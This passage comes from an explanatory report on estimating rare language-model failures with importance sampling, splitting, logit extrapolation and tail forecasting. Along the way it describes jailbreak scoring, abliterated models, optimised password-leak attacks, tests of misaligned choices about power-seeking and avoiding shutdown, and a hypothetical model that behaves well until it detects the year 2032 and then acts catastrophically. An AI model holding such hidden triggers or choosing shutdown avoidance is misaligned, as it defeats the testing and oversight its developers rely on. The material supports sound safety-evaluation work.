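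An 800-fold saving is equivalent to nearly three rows in the earlier cost table, and a 20-fold saving to a little over one. The estimates were still rough, however. With 128 samples each on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That may be accurate enough for a developer to distinguish a failure that will happen ten times a year from one that will happen ten thousand times, but not to compare two similar models. Progress towards writing a particular word is also much easier to define than progress towards, say, deceiving a user.

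### Does the saving grow as models get safer?

If a failure becomes rarer but a proposal can still produce it just as often, the saving grows in proportion, because plain sampling needs more samples and importance sampling doesn't. Some evidence fits this. Angell and colleagues found a wider gap between their method and plain sampling for sycophancy than for made-up facts, which were more common. Yang and colleagues report much larger savings for much rarer events, although they used a different method and different models.

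Kim and colleagues also found that savings generally rose as failures became rarer. They could compare savings directly across failure rates because a larger vote made the same model more reliable.

| Model and problem | Votes | Failure rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 4 | 0.87% | 1.1 times |
| | 8 | 0.13% | 2.8 times |
| | 16 | 0.095% | 156 times |
| GPT-OSS, fish length | 8 | 0.052% | 3.3 times |
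| | 16 | 0.025% | 3.8 times |
| | 24 | 0.017% | 3.6 times |

Rarity alone can't explain these results. Between 8 and 16 votes, Gemini's failure rate fell by only a quarter, while the saving rose 57-fold. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell by two-thirds across the table, and the saving hardly changed. Voting changed the makeup of Gemini's failures by removing the scattered errors and leaving the one multiplication it consistently got wrong.

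Safety work may reduce the savings from importance sampling. Kim and colleagues suggest using the learned proposal to find concentrated failures and train them away. Doing this for 35 × 43 would make Gemini more reliable, but the remaining failures would be scattered, and the next proposal might save almost nothing. The same would happen with a chat model if the developer fixed its best-known weaknesses first. A safer model may also need stronger steering before it fails, which makes the importance weights more variable.

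Importance sampling is therefore likely to save more on a known failure as it becomes rarer, if its cause stays the same, and less on estimating the overall failure rate as developers remove the causes they can find. None of these experiments followed a model through successive rounds of safety training, so we can't tell from them how soon the saving on the overall rate would shrink.

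## Can a rare failure be reached through more common ones?

Importance sampling works best when the tester already has a way to produce failures. Splitting, also called subset simulation, can start without one because it builds on near misses. The tester takes the most severe cases from an ordinary sample, searches around them for worse ones, and repeats the search from those until it reaches a failure.

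In *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), Zuev credits the modern version of the method to Au and Beck, who developed it in 2001 to estimate how often earthquakes would make tall buildings and bridges fail. The underlying idea is much older, according to *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016).

### Climbing in steps of ten

Zuev introduces the method with coin flips. The chance of 20 heads in a row is about one in a million, but it is the product of 20 chances of one half, each of which is easy to estimate.

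For a language model, suppose a judge gives every use a severity score s, and a use counts as a failure if s reaches some limit τ. The tester chooses a series of rising thresholds b₁, b₂ and so on, ending at τ. The failure rate is then:

p = P(s ≥ b₁) × P(s ≥ b₂ | s ≥ b₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ bₘ₋₁)

Each factor after the first is the share of cases above one threshold that also reach the next. If every factor is a tenth, six of them make one in a million. The thresholds don't have to be known in advance, because the tester can set them along the way:

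1. Draw 1,000 cases from the distribution of interest and score them.
2. Keep the 100 most severe. The lowest score among them becomes the next threshold.
3. Starting from each of the 100, make nine small random changes in a row. If a change takes the score below the threshold, undo it and count the previous case again. This takes 900 new tests and brings the total above the threshold back to 1,000.
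4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the cases are failures.
5. Multiply the final share of failures by a tenth for every threshold passed.

The changes also have to account for how common each case is in the original distribution, or the search would drift towards cases that hardly ever occur. The usual algorithm therefore accepts a change only half the time when the new value is half as common as the old one.

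Reaching a failure rate of one in a million takes six levels. The first needs 1,000 tests and the other five need 900 each, for a total of 5,500. The next table uses the earlier chat price of $0.0125 per test.

| Failure rate (p) | Levels | Tests with splitting | Cost | Plain tests for one failure on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3 | 2,800 | $35 | 1,000 | $12.50 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 3,700 | $46 | 10,000 | $125 |
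| 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 5,500 | $69 | 1 million | $12,500 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9 | 8,200 | $103 | 1 billion | $12.5 million |

If a failure is ten times rarer, plain sampling needs ten times as many tests, while splitting needs only 900 more. For an agent that costs $5 a run, finding a one-in-a-million failure would cost $27,500 with splitting instead of $5 million with plain sampling. Splitting would also take a while, because the nine changes to each case have to be made one after another. If each task lasts two hours, the 46 rounds take almost four days, however many copies of the agent run in parallel.

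These test counts give only a rough estimate. Every level adds error, and with 1,000 independent cases at each of six levels, the final relative error would be about 23%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 30,000 tests. In practice the cases aren't independent, because each one is a slightly altered copy of another. Zuev ran the method 100 times on an event with a probability of about one in 8 billion, using 3,000 cases per level. The estimates had a standard deviation of 74% of their mean, compared with about 17% for independent cases. If similarity between cases increased the error by the same factor in the one-in-a-million example, a 10% error would take roughly half a million tests, still far fewer than the 100 million that plain sampling needs.

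### What the climb depends on

Zuev's event was the sum of 1,000 random numbers exceeding a limit, so severity rose smoothly up to the point of failure. Many language model failures have no intermediate degrees of severity. For example, a maths answer is right or wrong, and a model either refuses a dangerous request or complies.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, call the hand-made severity score the method's bottleneck, and note that jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) have no natural one. They use a learned score instead. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, processes each conversation, and the score measures how closely its internal activity resembles its activity on known jailbreaks. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values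 were uncertain by about 28%. The tester needs labelled jailbreaks to build the score and more of them to correct for its errors, so this approach helps to measure a known kind of failure but not to discover a new one. A later section covers *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which instead works step by step through a model's internal activations.

Even with a good score, the search can head toward the wrong failure. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) constructed a system that can fail in two ways. One failure happens about 3 times in 100,000 uses, but severity hardly rises until just before it occurs. The other happens only 3 times in 10 million, but severity rises steeply at first. Early in the search, the most severe cases are mostly those leading to the rarer failure, so the method keeps them and discards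 the rest.

*Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) ran splitting on this system 100 times with 500 cases per level. In 77 runs, splitting missed the more common failure and gave an estimate that was far too low. The average over all 100 runs was 2.4 in 100,000, not far from the true 3.2, so the other 23 runs must have averaged about three times the true rate, and almost no single run was close. As with importance sampling and the unknown region in the previous section, the tester would see nothing wrong. The paper's remedy is to divide the cases into groups that move through the levels separately, which gives cases that progress slowly at first a better chance of surviving.

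In another of Breitung's examples, which had four equally likely regions of failure, only nine of 50 runs found all four. More cases per level would help, but a tester who doesn't know that a region is missing has no reason to run them. Breitung recommends using the method only when some other method can confirm the result.

Splitting works worst on failures that have no detectable intermediate steps. Suppose a model behaves normally unless a message contains one particular phrase. A message with most of the phrase gets the same score as any other, so the tester can't use scores to pick out messages that are closer to causing the failure. The tester has to sample at random instead, which takes 1/p tests on average to find one failure.

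### Runaway answers

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) tested splitting on 12 language models using answer length, which is easy to score. Its method, RareTrap, only requires sending prompts and reading the replies, so it also works on commercial models.

Splitting requires prompts that can be changed slightly, and it requires knowing how common each version is. Nobody knows that for real user messages, so RareTrap creates its own distribution of prompts. It draws 200 random numbers, and a fixed formula converts them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small "surrogate" model, where every token has a position. It then replaces each point with the nearest token, and the 40 tokens form the prompt. Slightly changing the 200 numbers swaps some of the tokens. The resulting prompts are unreadable strings of characters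 from several scripts.

Eshra and colleagues looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and for extreme repetition, which they measured by how few of an answer's two-, three- and four-token sequences were distinct. The models often wrote that the prompt was unreadable, or that they should ask for clarification, but then kept generating text. In one response, GPT-OSS-20B wrote "Wait, I'm stuck" and then continued for about 19,000 more tokens.

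Eshra and colleagues made 40 estimates for the ten open-weight models, using two surrogates and both behaviours for each model. In 16 cases, the behaviour was so common that 200 plain tests were enough. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning ran past the limit on every prompt. For the two commercial models, they tested only length.

| Model and reasoning effort | Length that counts as a failure | Estimated rate | Tests |
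|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 0.023% | 3,700 |

A safety filter may explain part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude, because it blocked 73% of the initial prompts before Claude could answer them. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's runaway answers, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance and the model returned no visible text.

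Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against plain sampling in four configurations, with five RareTrap runs in each. In every configuration, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered.

None of the failures RareTrap was tested on was rare by the standards of a large deployment. The lowest estimated rate, for Claude at medium effort, is about one in 4,300. Plain sampling would find a failure that common after about 4,300 tests on average, slightly more than the 3,700 RareTrap used. It would need many more to estimate the rate as precisely. For GPT-5.4, 1,900 plain tests would have produced about 25 runaway answers, enough to estimate the rate with an error of 20%. The large savings in the cost table begin at much lower failure rates, where RareTrap has not been tested.

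### How much the prompts matter

Eshra and colleagues stress that their figures are not deployment rates. People rarely send chatbots 40 tokens of mixed scripts, and the estimates also depend on the surrogate, the model whose embeddings are used to build the prompts. Changing the surrogate moved estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron-9B ran past 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own embeddings, but on 0.93% of those built from the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B.

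Using the same surrogate, the small model that supplies the gibberish prompts, may still allow a fair comparison between models, but only on that surrogate's prompts. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had similar rates of extreme repetition, at 5.7% and 5.0%. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning's rate was seven times as high as Qwen3.8-27B's. A developer choosing between the two models could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the surrogate.

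The tests also show that a step in the climb can make no progress when many answers have the same length. In one run on Qwen3-14B, so many answers were exactly 275 tokens long that the first two thresholds were both 275. The second step had not made the event any rarer, but the formula would still multiply by a tenth for it, making the estimate about ten times too low. That run took 5,500 tests and six levels, and Eshra and colleagues give no estimate for it. They acknowledge that such ties can bias the results and that RareTrap doesn't yet correct for them.

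Even answer length did not provide intermediate levels all the way to the failure. When the limit for Nemotron-9B was 100,000 tokens, the threshold jumped from 655 tokens to the limit, because an answer that failed to stop (a runaway) usually ran for as long as it was allowed to. The search still reached the runaways because they made up about 15% of answers longer than 655 tokens. If the share had been one in 10,000, the next levels would have collected ordinary long answers, which might or might not have led to a runaway.

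### From a less safe model to the real one

A developer can also reach a rare failure by changing the model instead of the prompt. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) does this with a method called Logit Path Extrapolation, which needs a less safe variant of the model in which the failure is common. Developers often have such a variant, since safety training usually starts from a model that has had none.

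Before choosing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The method blends the scores of the two models:

blended logits = α × (original model's logits) + (1 − α) × (less safe model's logits)

At α = 0 the blend is the less safe model, and at α = 1 it is the original. Pernice and Aranguri observed that once the failure rate is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They measure the rate at values of α where failures are still common, then extend the line to α = 1. If a blend fails 10% of the time at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, the predicted rate is 0.1% at α = 0.8 and 0.01% for the original model.

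They tested this on Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusing. The prompts came from the 200 standard harmful requests in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. For each prompt, the method began at α = 0.95 and lowered α in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 answers at each step, until at least half were harmful. From that starting point, it raised α again, sampling up to 100 answers per step, and stopped when a step produced no harmful answers. With these settings, a prompt needs at most 2,200 answers, however rare the failure.

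Pernice and Aranguri compared Logit Path Extrapolation with plain sampling on prompts where the original model never complied in 100 answers. They sampled 100,000 answers to each prompt and separated the prompts that produced at least one harmful answer from those that produced none. Logit Path Extrapolation distinguished the two groups as well as plain sampling did, using up to 30 times fewer answers.

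The score measures how well the method ranks prompts, not whether its failure rates are right. It would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too low. The result therefore supports using the method to decide which prompts to test further, but it doesn't show that a developer can rely on the predicted rate when deciding whether to release a model.

Some prompts may be in the wrong group, because 100,000 answers can miss a very rare failure, and the judge can misclassify a safe prompt with a single mistake.

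Logit Path Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but only a simple form of it that drew every answer entirely from the abliterated model. Pernice and Aranguri did not test against the version Angell and colleagues used, which keeps the weights under control through mixing and switching.

Small errors in the measured rates can become large errors in the predicted rate at α = 1. In the example above, suppose the true rate at α = 0.6 is 2% instead of 1%. A sample of 100 answers would still contain exactly one failure 27% of the time. A line through 10% and 2% reaches 0.08% at α = 1, eight times the original prediction. The stopping rule may also push estimates up. At a true rate of 0.3%, about a quarter of samples of 100 contain a failure, and those samples enter the fit with a rate of at least 1%. The fit leaves out the rest because they contain no failures.

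### When the trend breaks

Splitting works through increasingly severe outputs from one model, while Logit Path Extrapolation works through a series of models that get closer to the real one. The extrapolation needs only a pass-or-fail judge, so it suits refusals better than splitting does. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to whole test pipelines, including multi-turn conversations. But it needs the logits of both models, which outside testers of commercial models usually can't get.

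When splitting succeeds, the tester gets examples of the real model failing, which a person can check. Logit Path Extrapolation predicts a rate without any such examples, so it can give a plausible number even if the two models fail in different ways. In a hypothetical example from a reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post, the less safe model often calls the user a "numbskull" but almost never a "buffoon", whereas the original model uses "numbskull" in one in a million answers and "buffoon" in one in 100,000. Blending in the less safe model makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation predicts one insult per million answers, when the true rate is 11 per million.

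A developer can test the line by sampling from blends closer to the original model, but this soon becomes expensive. If the failure rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and the line predicts one in a million at α = 1, the predicted rate falls tenfold for every 0.1 increase in α. Seeing about ten failures at α = 0.8 would take 100,000 answers, or $1,250 at the chat price, and would leave the last hundredfold drop unchecked. The same test would cost $12,500 at α = 0.9 and $125,000 on the original model, the same as plain sampling.

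## Can tests that saw no failure predict failures at deployment scale?

Logit Path Extrapolation follows a trend from less safe models to the real one. Jones and colleagues instead use tail extrapolation, which fits a curve to the riskiest queries in a small test and extends it to the rarer, even riskier queries that a larger deployment will contain. This doesn't require a second model or any example of a failure. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from as many as 500,000.

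### What a safe answer leaves out

If a model answers 1,000 harmful requests safely, the results look the same whether its chance of failing on the riskiest request was one in 1,000 or one in a trillion, because each answer only shows whether the model failed that time. The elicitation probability, e(x), distinguishes these cases because it measures the chance of failure on a query x. Comparing it across queries also shows how quickly the risk rises from a typical query to the worst one, and the forecast extends that trend.

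Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes a very large number of samples. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by choosing one harmful sentence per topic and calculating the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. They did this by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens, which takes only one pass through the model. A probability of 10⁻³⁰ is as easy to calculate this way as one of 10⁻³.

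### Extending the line

Among n random queries, the riskiest will have roughly the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues forecast this value in four steps, using natural logarithms:

1. Convert each query's elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log e(x)). The score rises with the probability and has no upper limit.
2. Rank the scores and estimate the survival function, S(ψ), which is the share of all queries that score above ψ. With m queries in the test, the highest score gets a share of 1/(m + 1), the next gets 2/(m + 1), and so on.
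3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: log S = aψ + b. The slope, a, is negative.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score.

The result is:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper's formula has a sign error in log n − b. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which builds on the method, gives the correct form.

Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the top 1 in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If ψ follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent by 1.5.

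| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |
| 10 billion | 0.23 | 58% |

With the sign as printed, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99.6%.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare extremes, gives a reason to expect a straight line. One of its main theorems is that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three shapes, whatever distribution the draws come from. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the survival function becomes a straight line far enough into the tail.

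The theorem doesn't determine which of the three shapes applies to a given model, or how many queries a test needs to reach the straight part. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws of training, in which a model's error falls predictably as developers use more computing power. Keeping the worst of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so they suggest it may follow a similar law. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but only experiments can show whether real models follow it.

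### Three measures of risk

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example, it is 1.7% for 100,000 queries. This risk matters most when an attacker can reuse an effective prompt.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million would produce the failure at least 10% of the time.

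The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − Π (1 − e(xᵢ))

If the line in the example held for all queries, the overall failure rate would be about 1.3 in a million, and 100,000 queries would have a 12% chance of producing at least one failure. That is much higher than the 1.7% for the riskiest query alone, because many smaller risks add up. Jones and colleagues also found that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure.

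About 90% of the failures in the example would come from the riskiest 1 in 1,000 queries. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would therefore rely almost entirely on the part of the line beyond the data.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each question to draw out the answer. The researchers removed queries that contained a key word from the answer, then measured the elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They made forecasts from small random subsets of the queries and compared them with the results from much larger subsets.

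In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The "queries" were 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business might give the model to set it up in a role such as sales or medical assistant. The researchers wanted to know how often such a prompt would lead the model to choose the misaligned answer.

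The baseline, called the log-normal method, fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each test, so ordinary queries influenced the forecast as well as extreme ones. The next table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, where an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
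| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The errors for worst-query risk were uneven. For dangerous information, 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three on average. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the case that Jones and colleagues highlight, were more accurate, with 86% within one order of magnitude.

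Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error, and the line made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Increasing the test size from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the line's average error from 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3 but hardly changed the baseline's.

Part of the remaining error comes from which queries happen to end up in the test. The error halved when Jones and colleagues averaged their forecasts of behaviour frequency over many test sets, but a developer with only one test set can't do this.

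The paper also uses the forecasts to divide a search budget. Suppose a tester can buy either 50,000 attack prompts written by a cheap model or 5,000 written by a better one. The tester tries a few hundred from each, extends each trend line to the full number of prompts, and chooses the model with the higher forecast. Across 223 versions of this choice between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. The method could therefore help a developer search more efficiently even if its absolute numbers were unreliable.

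### What the forecast costs

Calculating the probability of an exact sentence takes little compute, but that probability may be far lower than the probability of a harmful answer, because a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. The main experiment shows that the tail can follow a predictable curve, but its numbers aren't estimates of how often Claude would help someone make a weapon.

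Jones and colleagues checked this with a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained a key word. The forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. When no test query failed more than half the time but a deployment query did, the forecast correctly predicted this in 75% of cases. But 100 answers can't measure a probability below 1%, so this experiment provides little evidence about queries that fail once in a million tries.

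Measuring such queries by sampling would cost far more than finding a real failure by sampling new queries. In the worked example, a query at the top 1 in 100 fails once in a million answers. Sampling a million answers to each of 1,000 queries would cost $12.5 million at the earlier chat price. At an overall failure rate of 1.3 in a million, plain sampling of new queries would find a real failure after about 750,000 answers, for about $9,400.

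Tail extrapolation reduces the number of different queries a developer needs, but it saves money only if each elicitation probability is cheap to measure. To lower that cost, Jones and colleagues suggest either stopping early on queries unlikely to rank in the top ten or using importance sampling. Angell and colleagues have since used their cheaper estimates to forecast harm on unseen queries.

### How far can ten points reach?

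Only ten scores determine the line, however large the test is. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that extreme value methods use only a small number of extreme observations, and that their guarantees depend on that number rather than on the full sample size.

A small error in those scores can change the forecasts a lot. In the worked example, suppose the elicitation probability at the top 1 in 1,000 is really 10⁻³·⁵ or 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, about three times higher or lower. The forecast for 100,000 queries then becomes 6.4% or 0.3% instead of 1.7%. Behaviour frequency changes much more. On the original line, one query in 2.4 billion would fail more than half the time. On the altered lines, one in 36 million or one in 2.5 trillion would. Over 10 billion uses, the higher rate would give about 280 such queries and the lower rate probably none.

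Jones and colleagues needed to measure the true failure risk at deployment scale, so their experiments covered deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the test. They think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to 10 billion spans seven orders of magnitude, and a curve that looks straight over the first three could bend over the next four.

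Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution. In practice, attackers change their prompts in response to the model, and people find new uses for more capable systems. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two mixes of inputs can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases, because a few new inputs can change the maximum. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, which would reduce this problem and could give a developer warning before the risk crossed a chosen limit.

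### Why forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast's error into parts with different causes. One part comes from chance variation in the ten highest scores, which affects every model and usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that one query in m + 1 exceeds the top score in a test of m queries. On a logarithmic average, the true fraction is about 1.8 times smaller. This error is smaller for the scores below the top one, so the line is too steep. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, a forecast for 100 times as many queries as in the test is on average as high as the true worst case for 460 times as many.

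*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, describes this as an error on the side of safety. The later version adds that a developer can't rely on it as a safety margin, because its size depends on the tail's shape, the number of scores used and the length of the extrapolation. Changing the shares assigned to the ranked scores can remove the bias, but most of the random error remains.

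The forecast also depends on the shape of the tail. It is too low if the scores of rarer queries rise faster than the line, and too high if they level off.

The worst underestimates occur when the test misses a rare kind of input. Suppose one query in 100,000 belongs to a kind that nearly always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 10 million will contain about 100. The ten highest test scores then come from ordinary queries, so the line describes only those and omits the rare kind's share of the unseen failure mass. A better curve can't fix this if scores on common inputs reveal little about scores on the rare kind.

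Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on real prompts, using messages marked as toxic in WildChat, the public collection of conversations. They measured the probability that 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families would begin a reply with an offensive word. With 44 prompts in the test, for every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the median underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no consistent trend as models got larger.

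However, the forecasts didn't always err in the same direction. In a related analysis of Qwen3-0.6B, again with forecasts for ten times as many prompts as were tested, the average forecast was too low when the test had 1,000 prompts, slightly too high when it had 5,000 and much too high when it had 25,000. A developer therefore can't assume that forecasts will keep getting more accurate as the test gets larger.

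### Training the model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the straight line describes it better. They take a large set of inputs and repeatedly split it at random into a small test and a large stand-in for deployment. Each time, they fit the line to the test scores, measure how far its predictions are from the highest scores in the stand-in, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the squared error, which they call the forecastability loss.

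A rule called the improving-only mask blocks any part of an adjustment that would work by raising an input's risk score. The training also includes a term that preserves the model's ordinary abilities.

They tried this in two small settings:

- In the **password game**, Qwen3-0.6B had instructions never to reveal a secret password. Each test had 44 prompts and each deployment had 891. Of the 935 prompts for each password, three were attacks optimised by computer, so the test usually contained none of these. The researchers trained on 33 passwords and checked the forecasts on seven others.
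- In the **gridworld**, a simple agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal. About one layout in 650 was full of traps. Each test had 96 layouts and each deployment had 1,920.

The table compares forecastability training with direct training to reduce failures, and with correcting the original model's forecasts afterwards. It shows the factor by which each approach reduced the squared forecast error.

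| Approach | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability training | 60 | 14 |
| Direct training to reduce failures | Under 6 | 15 |
| Correction only | Under 6 | 6 |
| Forecastability training with correction | 75 | 52 |
| Direct training with correction | Under 6 | 26 |

In the password game, the typical error in forecasts of the highest leak probability fell from a factor of about 57 to a factor of less than 2. In the gridworld, forecastability training had no advantage over direct training until the researchers corrected both sets of forecasts. The errors that remained after forecastability training were more regular, so a simple correction removed more of them.

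### Safer, or only easier to forecast?

The forecastability loss rewards accurate predictions whether the risk is high or low. A model that revealed its password to everyone would do well on it, because its behavior would be perfectly predictable. Any gain in safety therefore has to come from how the developer constrains the training. In an early version without the mask, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to more than 50%.

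With the mask, the main method also made the models safer. In the password game, both it and direct training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. In the gridworld, the agent's worst shortfall from the best possible score fell by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for direct training.

The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have improved its score by leaking the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer answers from each version of a larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The original leaked the password in 388 answers, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token. Neither trained version leaked it. By the rule of three, this excludes leak rates above about one in 2,700 on those prompts, if the answers are independent.

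Much of the improvement in the forecasts came from lowering all the risk scores and bringing them closer together, which leaves less room for error. In a harder version of the password game, the main method reduced the squared error 185-fold. But when the researchers rescaled the trained model's scores to about the spread of a straightened version of the original tail, the error was five times larger than before training. They consider the gain from this compression real, and the rescaling only one way to adjust for it. Still, the rescaled result suggests that the model became easier to forecast mainly because its risks became tiny, and that its tail did not become more regular.

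They also developed a gentler method that keeps scores near their original values and limits compression. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in the same game, and 3.5-fold after rescaling. It lowered the highest leak probability by 2.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 44.5 for the main method. A developer would choose the main method for the greatest reduction in risk, or the gentler one if they want earlier test results to remain valid.

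A forecast can also be accurate when the model is broken. In the first training runs on toxic WildChat prompts, forecasts improved in all 12 cases. But when Schwarzer and Niekum checked three of the models on 16 ordinary prompts, none gave a usable reply, and most of the output was asterisks. Failures are easy to forecast for a model that writes only asterisks, because it never produces offensive words. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had applied to a different token from the one the risk score measured. Direct training caused the same collapse. With the penalty on the correct token, the gentler method reduced the squared error 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts, and the resulting models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

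Neither experiment shows that training can make an unknown kind of failure predictable. The optimised attacks and trap-filled layouts were rare in each small test, but the training data included other examples of both. A developer who already has such examples can test them directly. Schwarzer and Niekum expect their method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small tests of familiar kinds of input.

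In a further version of the password game, the test contained only the mildest prompts and the deployment contained the other kinds. The original model's typical forecast error rose from a factor of about 57 to about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Training with the same split reduced the error to a factor of less than 5, but this required samples of the deployment prompts. Shifts absent from the training data were not tested.

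## Can a failure's probability be estimated without finding an example?

Importance sampling and splitting make failures easier to find, but both estimate the probability as zero if the tester finds no input that triggers the failure. Any method that depends on an example therefore takes at least as much work as finding one, and finding one can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to calculate.

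*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an extreme case of a probability that can be estimated without an example. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that is quick to compute. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically impossible. But the hashes behave like random numbers, so the probability of any particular one is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 10⁷⁷.

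Wu and Hilton use the term low probability estimation for estimating how likely a behaviour is when it is too rare for plain sampling to observe within the budget. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which hopes to solve the problem by analysing a model's internals.

### The case for looking inside the model

The talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a model looks for signs of the current year in everything it reads, behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something catastrophic. Testers would have to write convincing news from 2032 to provoke this failure, and a capable model might spot the inconsistencies. The failure rate would be zero today and could be close to 100% in 2032.

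Hilton suggests looking for a distribution of inputs instead of a single input. A tester who can't guess who will be president in 2032 can randomise the name, along with many other details, so that a tiny share of the documents might convince the model. Sampling would almost never produce one. But an algorithm that examined the network might find three neurons that each detect one detail, and determine that the catastrophe occurs if all three fire at once.

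ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the arithmetic for a similar case. If three independent conditions each hold for one input in a million, all three hold for one in 10¹⁸. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ tests to find one such input, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million, or $37,500 at the earlier chat price. That would give only about one hit per condition, so the result would be very rough. The same 100 million tests could measure all three conditions with a 10% error each, at a cost of $1.25 million.

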